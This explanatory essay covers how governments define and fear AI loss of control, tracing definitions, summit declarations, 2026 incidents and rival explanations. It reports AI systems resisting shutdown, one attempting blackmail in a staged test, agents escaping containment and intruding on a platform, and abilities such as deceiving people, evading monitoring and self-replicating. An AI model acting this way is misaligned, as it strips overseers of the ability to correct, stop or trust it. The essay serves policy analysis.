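# Why governments fear losing control of AI, and how that fear shapes early regulation

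## What governments mean by losing control of AI

Loss of control, in AI policy, is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the idea in the early decades of computing. Since 2024 it has also appeared in official and semi-official texts. A Chinese standards committee and experts drafting guidance for the European Commission have published versions of it, and two US senators have included one in a bill. Their wording differs, and the differences determine which events a rule would cover.

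### The machines in question

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, a developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. A general-purpose AI model, a category used in European law, can do many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Which models qualify changes every few months, so lawmakers who want a fixed line sometimes set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, change and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

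An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. It may search the web, run code, send messages or hand parts of a job to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which can give bad advice but relies on a person to act on it, an agent can carry out a bad plan itself. Much therefore depends on alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system is misaligned when the two differ.

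Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Researchers have long used that term only for AI that surpasses humans, so a White House document about super intelligence may concern ordinary software.

### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, comes from the broadest international group to define loss of control. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". This strict definition excludes incidents in which engineers can easily retake a system, however alarming they are. Read literally, it also excludes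 cases in which a thief or a hostile state runs the system, because somebody then controls it.

The European Union defines loss of control in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Code lists loss of control, along with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, among its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). A list of possible sources follows, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The definition covers losses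 of control that are temporary or cause no catastrophe. It does not specify which humans must have lost the ability. The developer of an open-weight model, for example, cannot shut down other people's copies, though each user can still shut down their own.

China's text describes a sequence of events, while the other two state a condition. The official English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the country's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. An independent translation by the China Media Project (2024) is more tentative, with "it is not ruled out" where the official version has "there is a risk". The passage does not define control or specify how bad the outcome must be or whether people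 could recover. TC260 classes this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and threats to the traditional social order, which is odd to a Western reader. The table of risks and remedies lists only one technical measure for it, emergency management and control for AI in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, though, TC260 asks developers for reliable "alignment algorithms" and asks users in those sectors to keep AI under human authorisation.

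The three descriptions would treat the same incident differently. In a hypothetical case, engineers order a model to stop, but it keeps running for a day on servers they cannot reach, until somebody finds the right building and cuts the power. Under the European wording, this is an outcome to prevent, because the engineers could not reliably shut the model down. Bengio and colleagues would not count it as a loss of control, because the engineers recovered control at modest cost. Whether it resembles TC260's scenario depends on why the model kept running. A stuck process would not fit, but a model that had copied itself to the servers would be much closer.

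Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, noticed the same gap between the European definition and the previous edition of the international report. They worry that without a shared definition officials will raise false alarms over small malfunctions and miss real early warnings. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. "Deviation" is a nuisance that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction. The European definition covers even the mildest grade, as does a bill they quote from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill's list includes a system that "operates beyond the scope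 intended by human designers or operators", which, read alone, would cover a shop's chatbot that starts giving tax advice.

### Capability and tendency

According to most accounts, an AI system can escape control only if it has both the capability to undermine control and a tendency to use that capability.

Suppose a small firm gives an agent the job of keeping its online shop running over a holiday weekend. An engineer sees strange charges and tries to pause the agent. If the agent can find an administrator's password and use it to cancel the pause, it has the capability to override the engineer, but this does no harm as long as it stops when told to. Training might instead have left the agent with a tendency to treat every interruption as a fault to repair, but no way to find the password. It would then try to cancel the pause and fail, and the engineer could see the attempt in the log.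 The agent keeps running against the engineer's wishes only if it has both the capability and the tendency. Even then, the owner can call the hosting company and have the account closed, so a loss of control in the international report's sense would take far more than one such agent.

Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that would matter, which include planning and acting over long periods, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines. They add "situational awareness", meaning that a system can use information about itself or its setting, for instance to recognise that it is being tested. This requires much less than the self-awareness in the Chinese scenario. Bengio and colleagues define each ability by what a system observably does and don't assume that it has experiences. The agent in the shop wouldn't need experiences to cause trouble.

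The tendency can have several causes. Someone might build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free. Researchers worry more often about accidents of training. A developer may specify the goal badly, as the firm did when it wrote "keep the shop running" and forgot to add "unless we tell you to stop". Or the developer may specify the goal well, but the system may still learn the wrong one from its examples. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent got around the level as skilfully as before but went past the coin to the old spot.

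Bengio and colleagues add the condition that people must deploy the system somewhere it can do damage. They break this down into how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with rights over cloud servers has opportunities to do damage that a customer-service bot lacks. This condition may be the most useful part of the analysis for regulators. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on it because nobody yet understands well how particular capabilities and tendencies would combine to cause a loss of control. An official can already ask, however, whether a system needs the administrator's password.

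Experts who accept this outline still disagree widely about how likely the outcome is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others consider any such catastrophe implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different forecasts of what systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Two governments can therefore share a definition of the danger and still disagree widely about how much to spend on it.

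### Four things that officials call control

So far "control" has meant people's ability to direct, correct and stop a machine. Officials also use the word for at least three other relationships.

One meaning of "control" is state control of companies. In New Delhi in 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported. He was rejecting global governance of AI, which concerns who has authority over developers. Someone can agree with him and still want every model to have a working off switch.

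Losing control of AI can also mean losing political control of information. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, which an authority can enforce with penalties. An obedient model can be a problem for a censor because it does what its user asks, even when the user asks about something forbidden.

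Governments also use "control" to mean human command of weapons. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, officials adopted a non-binding text on military AI that called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The text concerns who decides to fire, so a launch program that followed its instructions perfectly would still go against it if a commander had handed the program that decision. China's refusal is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the prospect of AI escaping its developers' control.

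Engineers and soldiers used the term "loss of control" long before it was applied to AI. Stix and colleagues found it used for aircraft that leave their flight path, cars that skid, and, in American defence documents, an adversary taking over a weapon. TC260 also uses it in this ordinary sense, for finance or traffic systems that fail after misuse or an attack, a few pages before its scenario of AI seizing power. A count of how often a government mentions losing control will therefore overstate how often it means AI that nobody can stop.

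A text can easily shift from one meaning to another without marking the change. In TC260's English text, AI-generated content may end up "threatening the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security", a list that runs from harm to people to the protection of political doctrine. The shift is even harder to notice in Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. Translators have to choose between the two words or use both. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short news notice about the framework, translates the same title with "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence, while the newsletter AI Safety in China prints "safety/security".

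In China, human control of AI can also mean control by the Communist Party. In a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes the framework's second version as a move towards keeping technology under human control. Wang says it is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer write of a fear in the party that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The party's concern for human control may be sincere, since a system that copied itself across the world's servers would threaten the party along with everybody else. But when officials justify a measure as keeping AI under human control, its clauses may restrict what people can say.

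### Control that nobody seizes

All three official definitions centre on an AI system that people can no longer govern. Bengio and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, which can happen without such a system. In this case, people come to rely on AI so heavily for making decisions and running important institutions that they gradually lose control. Their chapter on loss of control concentrates on the active kind, in which a system works to undermine oversight.

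Passive loss of control could look undramatic. A benefits office might let software recommend decisions, then let it make the easy ones, and ten years later employ nobody who could decide a hard case without it. The software would never have disobeyed, and the minister could still switch it off, but doing so would leave a million people unpaid.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kulveit and others on how loss of control might spread to a whole society. The economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, because the incentives inside each reward the drift, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Chin and colleagues complain that most writing about losing control never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach,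 and then to reach them reliably. They give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but goes hungry for lack of cooking skills. On this view, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. One must also always ask who has lost control and at what level, since a town may lose its say over how its buses run but still choose who governs it.

That also lets them reply to critics who say humanity never had control of its future and so cannot lose it. Control comes in degrees, and people have some of it over some things. But this sense of losing control is so broad that, by their own account, it was happening long before AI. A legislator could hardly turn it into a duty for one company, because in the benefits office case no single developer did anything wrong. The system could also be shut down the whole time, which met the duty that most obviously follows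 from the official definitions.

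## How researchers' warnings reached governments

In 2023, two European leaders quoted the same sentence by AI researchers in major speeches, which makes it unusually easy to trace how expert warnings reached official texts. By that November, China, the United States and the European Union had agreed on a declaration that mentioned control of AI. Later summits mostly dropped the subject, but a series of incidents brought it back in 2026.

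### From open letters to Bletchley Park

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm.

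The second warning was a single sentence, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by its launch on 30 May, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, and politicians could quote it without committing themselves to anything.

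In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the experts' warning in her annual State of the Union speech and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (ANSA, 2023). In October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the warning in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He connected it to losing control of AI, although the warning does not contain the word "control". He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told his audience not to lose sleep over this and added that some experts think it will never happen. He wanted to act anyway because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

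Chinese diplomats were using similar language by then. In July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first open meeting on AI. China Daily (2023) reported that the briefers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also reported that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for warning and response mechanisms to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". There is no evidence that either briefer supplied the ambassador's phrase.

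The summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, in England, produced the first shared text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists 28 countries and the EU. They agreed that substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they asked developers for plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The declaration says nothing else about control. The governments accepted the researchers' account of the danger to the extent of agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they left out extinction and the moratorium that researchers had proposed. Instead, they agreed to consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Sunak had already said that Britain would not rush to regulate, since nobody could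 write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

Agreement also narrowed the next day, when the talks turned to practical steps and a smaller group discussed testing new models together with the companies that make them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but does not list China.

### What later summits did with the wording

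Three more summits followed, and only one of them produced more specific language on control.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Wording on AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | None |
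| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and the EU but not the US or the UK | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 endorsers, including China, the US, the UK and the EU | None |

The ministers in Seoul went furthest. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the summit's texts, they recognised that a model might evade oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Like researchers, they distinguished between capability and tendency, and they used the term "misalignment". They also planned to define, before the next summit, the level at which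 a model's risks become severe.

It is unclear why China did not join, or whether it objected to the wording. Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, are missing from the ministers' list too. Four months later, China's own standards committee published its scenario of AI seizing power, which is more dramatic than anything in the Seoul text.

The statement from the Paris summit (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) drops the subject of control and does not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by then. It covers access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment. Its short passage on safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promises further work on risks to "information integrity".

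China signed this time, but the United States and Britain did not, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", the Law Gazette reported. The US gave no formal reason, but American officials reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Neither government is on record as refusing to sign because of concerns about loss of control.

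The New Delhi summit regained broad support for a joint declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text was released, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92. The declaration never mentions control, but it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including in a passage that recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation, which had come to Delhi to reject global governance, could easily accept this wording.

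Loss of control disappeared from the summit declarations in 2025, even as some of the same governments were writing it into their own documents. Its absence does not show that governments had stopped worrying, because a declaration includes only what its least willing signatory will accept, and each host also chose its own theme.

### A scientific report that governments do not write

Bletchley's more lasting result was the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in 2025 and 2026. It grew out of Sunak's proposal for an expert panel modelled on the IPCC, with members nominated by the countries attending.

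Much of the International AI Safety Report's usefulness comes from its governance. Bengio chairs it and has final responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute, the testing body that Sunak founded as the AI Safety Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. A team of more than 30 writes the text. Outside specialists review early drafts of each part, and the writers then send a combined draft to three groups: an advisory panel of government nominees, a set of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and his colleagues incorporate the comments "where appropriate", so they decide which ones to use.

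Government delegates to the IPCC, the climate panel, approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, so their governments would be embarrassed to disown one. Nominees to the AI panel, by contrast, give only technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The International AI Safety Report is easy for rival governments to share because scientists from both China and the United States worked on it, and quoting it does not commit a government to a treaty or a rule. A Chinese official who quotes Anthropic's warning relies on an American company's account of its own product, and an American official who quotes a Chinese regulator also depends on a source from the rival country. The report's 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated panel members,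 two Tsinghua University professors among its senior advisers, and a researcher from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, among its writers. The United States is not listed as a nominating country, although Americans hold many of the writing and advisory posts. The senior advisers also include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known sceptic of forecasts of AI catastrophe, which makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

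It is unclear whether the international report has changed what governments write. In Seoul, leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China, affirmed that they would use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The list in TC260's scenario overlaps with the report's, but TC260 could have found those ideas in the open research literature, where they had been for years. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises particular safeguards if a model shows a particular ability. But the New Delhi declaration, which his government negotiated the same month, has neither and does not mention the report.

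### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, the evidence for loss of control consisted mostly of arguments and staged tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* recounts one such test, disclosed by Anthropic in May 2025, in which one of the company's models attempted blackmail when told that it would be shut down. Because the scenario was invented, a minister could reasonably ask whether anything like it would happen outside the laboratory.

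*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, argued that rapid progress on global rules might become politically feasible only after a crisis. The events of that summer fell short of a crisis, but they involved real AI systems.

In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI intruded on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

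OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that the company would pause part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The work resumed after new safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access.

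None of these incidents was a loss of control in the international report's strict sense, because people found out and regained control, though the Hugging Face intrusion comes much closer to meeting the European definition. The incidents are good evidence that current agents can get past barriers that competent engineers built to hold them, but weak evidence on whether an agent could keep going for long once people had noticed. Still, they gave officials new evidence, because one case had an outside victim and a government body observed another directly. Since one developer was American and the other Chinese, neither country could treat escaping AI as a problem only in the other's industry.

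Officials responded more slowly and less directly than the incidents might suggest. In July, the month of the intrusion, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", but no report connects his remark to the intrusion. A senior Chinese diplomat, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security, warning that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. His warning was about what a rival's tools might do, rather than about a model that nobody can stop.

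The most forceful step in Washington had come earlier, in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. By early September the White House had a voluntary arrangement that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, Axios reported, but there was still no mandatory national framework.

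### The September warnings

That September the warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was "acting responsibly". He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The figure is Hubinger's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it made news because he is responsible for preventing that outcome at a leading company.

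Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic boss warns AI could 'outrun our ability' to control it*). Anthropic also wanted independent monitors to work inside AI companies. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the next day.

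By June Anthropic had set out its reasoning and was already urging rivals towards something like arms control. AI now helps build new AI. If a model with a slight fault in its goals helps design and train its successor, the fault may carry over or grow. The successor then helps build the next model, while people understand less of each step. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". By this reasoning, a slowdown would give developers time to find the fault before the next model inherits it. The argument depends on faults accumulating faster than developers correct them, and Anthropic admitted that how, or whether, the alignment problem gets solved was among the things it was "least certain about".

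Amodei addressed the whole industry because a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that carry on. The same is true of a country. President Trump dismissed the warnings with the lead over China in mind, while a Chinese state newspaper attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people suspect a sales technique when a rich company calls its own product dangerous, and there are good commercial reasons to. A firm with thousands of staff can absorb the costs of safety rules that would put a newcomer out of business. Limits on open-weight models would remove free alternatives to what the large firms sell. A slowdown might keep the companies that asked for it in the lead. In Paris, Vance argued that restricting AI would benefit incumbents, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Chatham House's *Is AI really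 getting out of control?* (2026) makes a more careful argument that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

The history only partly supports the charge that these warnings were commercially motivated. The pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have hurt the market leader, OpenAI, the most, since developers with models less capable than GPT-4 could have kept training while OpenAI waited. The letter's signatories objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders". One of them, Elon Musk, launched a competing AI company that same year, so the letter was not free of commercial interest. Coxon accused two employers by name, which is hard to read as marketing for them. Amodei has written that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves",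 in an essay covered by Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone*. That is weaker evidence against the charge, because an executive risks little by writing it.

Warnings from people with no commercial interest in AI are better evidence. The British institute that tested Kimi K3 is a government body. China's standards committee, which gave a similar warning, does not want to protect American laboratories from competition. The international report includes a chapter on the risk, although its contributors disagree about how likely it is.

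However, these sources are less independent than they look. Bengio signed the extinction statement and now chairs the report. Staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed its draft. Sunak boasted that AI companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models, and a testing body that needs such access has some reason to stay on good terms with them. A politician who treats the letter, the statement, the declaration and the report as four separate confirmations is counting some of the same people several times. The Kimi K3 finding is different because the institute saw a model leave a test environment and didn't have to rely on a forecast.

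The companies' motives matter more for judging a proposed rule than for judging the danger. An official can accept that agents sometimes get past their barriers and still ask whom a rule would burden. A duty that starts above a high compute threshold falls on the incumbents themselves, while a costly licence for publishing open weights would fall mostly on their competitors. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, and argued that they would need support from both Washington and Beijing.

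## Why rival political systems share the worry

Rishi Sunak led an elected government and Xi Jinping leads a one-party state, yet both have publicly warned that people could lose control of AI. At least six explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. They predict different things about which governments speak up, when, and what they talk about.

| Explanation | Who should speak up | When | About what |
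|---|---|---|---|
| Common hazard | Every government that follows the research, even without frontier developers at home | As models become more capable, and after incidents | AI that nobody can stop, whoever built it |
| Rival power | Rulers who accept no independent centre of power, above all one-party states | When AI or its makers gain influence | Anything beyond the ruler's reach, including speech and companies |
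| Voters and courts | Elected governments with worried publics | After public alarm and before elections | Harms that voters notice |
| Military accidents | Armed powers, above all nuclear ones | In times of tension, or when forces adopt AI | Weapons, command and escalation |
| Shared science | Governments whose advisers belong to international research networks | Soon after scientists publish warnings | The researchers' own list, such as deception and self-replication |
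| Securitisation | Officials who would gain authority or standing | In front of an audience that can grant it | Whichever threat justifies the powers they want |

### A danger to every state

A model that copied itself across the world's servers would affect countries other than the one that built it. Each government therefore has reason to fear other countries' laboratories as well as its own, and to want its rivals to be careful.

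Some Chinese officials talk as though they reason this way. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. It was published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2026, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI chose these statements to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so they are a poor guide to how often Chinese leaders discuss the subject.

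The timing of government action is weaker evidence that fear of losing control shapes policy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on when states would agree to stop racing, cites the sequence from the expert warnings of 2023 through the Bletchley summit to the institutions that governments had set up by 2025 as a sign that the perceived cost of losing control is "a concrete driver of state policy". But the same sequence would have occurred if governments were copying one another or trying to reassure voters. The summit declarations also dropped the subject in 2025, just as models were becoming more capable.

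A common danger also gives each government a reason to leave the precautions to others. A minister who fully believes the warnings may therefore say nothing, which makes this explanation hard to disprove.

### Rivals to the ruler

An AI system with its own money, servers and human helpers would be a rival source of power in any country, as would a company that controlled one. A one-party state has the most to lose, because its leaders accept no independent centre of power. This is why Sheehan and Singer remark that AI outside human control is also outside the party's control.

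Chinese officials to some extent treat loss of control over AI and forbidden speech as parts of one problem. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes TC260's security requirements for generative AI, under which providers should be cautious about models that can deceive humans or replicate or modify themselves. Under the same requirements, providers should suspend users who enter "illegal, unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day.

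The US government has also asserted its authority over companies, for example by forcing two Anthropic models offline. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, says the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan can be read to mean that the federal government intends to interfere more in private firms in the name of national security.

China's ambassador gave his warning only three months before Sunak gave his, which is too short a gap to show that one-party states worry first.

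### Voters and courts

An elected leader who ignores a fear that most voters share may lose office. If that risk explains the official warnings, they should be most frequent where the public is most worried.

Recent polls find wide concern about AI. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse. Americans and Canadians were the least hopeful that AI would make society better, and Nigerians were the most hopeful.

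In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in China, Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Asked to what extent they agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation, respondents in all seven countries showed strong support, with the highest in China, Britain and the United States. The researchers then showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Three features of the proposals varied independently and at random, so that the effect of each could be estimated: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about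 four times the effect of either other feature. Those who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Respondents in China also chose safety more often than innovation, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Neither survey shows how many people expect AI to escape control, and answers on that depend heavily on the question. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of pooled polls, reports 62 per cent agreement across 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control in ten countries. Agreement is only 28 per cent across five questions on the risk of extinction, though those come from two countries.

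The two leading AI powers don't fit the voter explanation. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40 per cent of Americans in Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13 per cent of their Chinese peers. Yet Beijing issues warnings about AI, while the American president plays down the danger. The political system doesn't seem to explain how worried young people are, since young Italians and Japanese were about as calm as young Chinese, and young Indians were as worried as young Americans.

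The Chinese public may be less calm about AI than it appears. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggests that among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. Chinese support for regulation also doesn't necessarily come from a fear of losing control of AI. In *Survey*, a poll of students at elite Chinese universities, 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, but the students ranked AI last among possible existential threats to humanity.

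In the United States, voter opinion explains the states' position better than the federal government's. In all 50 states, more people worry about too little AI regulation than too much. Nationally, 41 per cent expect federal rules not to go far enough and 27 per cent expect them to go too far, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models.

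Courts probably affect how an elected government acts on a worry more than whether it worries at all. An American regulator who wants to restrain a company may have to persuade a judge. CERRE notes that in antitrust cases in 2025, the federal government won against Google and lost against Meta.

### Soldiers and accidents

Military commanders have their own reasons to fear machines that act without permission. If an AI system misreads a radar signal or fires too early, the other side may take the accident for an attack. If this explains the shared worry, we would expect the nuclear powers to voice it most, and mainly about weapons.

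Some American and Chinese statements match closely. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed publicly that AI should not control nuclear weapons, two months after China had not joined the Seoul text on the same subject. China's ambassador, in the 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, asked governments to prevent "autonomous machine killing" and to make sure people could press a "stop button" at critical moments. The public may also see a special danger in military AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for international rules on AI in warfare than on AI at work or in policing.

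Fear of military accidents does little to explain why governments worry about AI escaping its developers' control. The European Union has no army, yet its Code of Practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk. TC260's scenario of AI seizing power does not involve a battlefield. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, also treats the two worries separately. Its questionnaire has one statement about machines making life-and-death decisions and another that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions.

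Armed forces also want AI because their rivals will have it. The same general can fear an accident and oppose a slowdown.

### Scientists with a common vocabulary

Officials who have never met may voice the same worry if their advisers read the same papers. Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements about extreme AI risks by experts and officials in China and the United States. They found computer scientists at Peking University warning that an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in AI's abilities, would by default end in catastrophe, and Bengio telling a US Senate committee about loss of control. They admit that they looked for people who acknowledged such risks, so they can show that the ideas circulate in both countries but not how many experts hold them.

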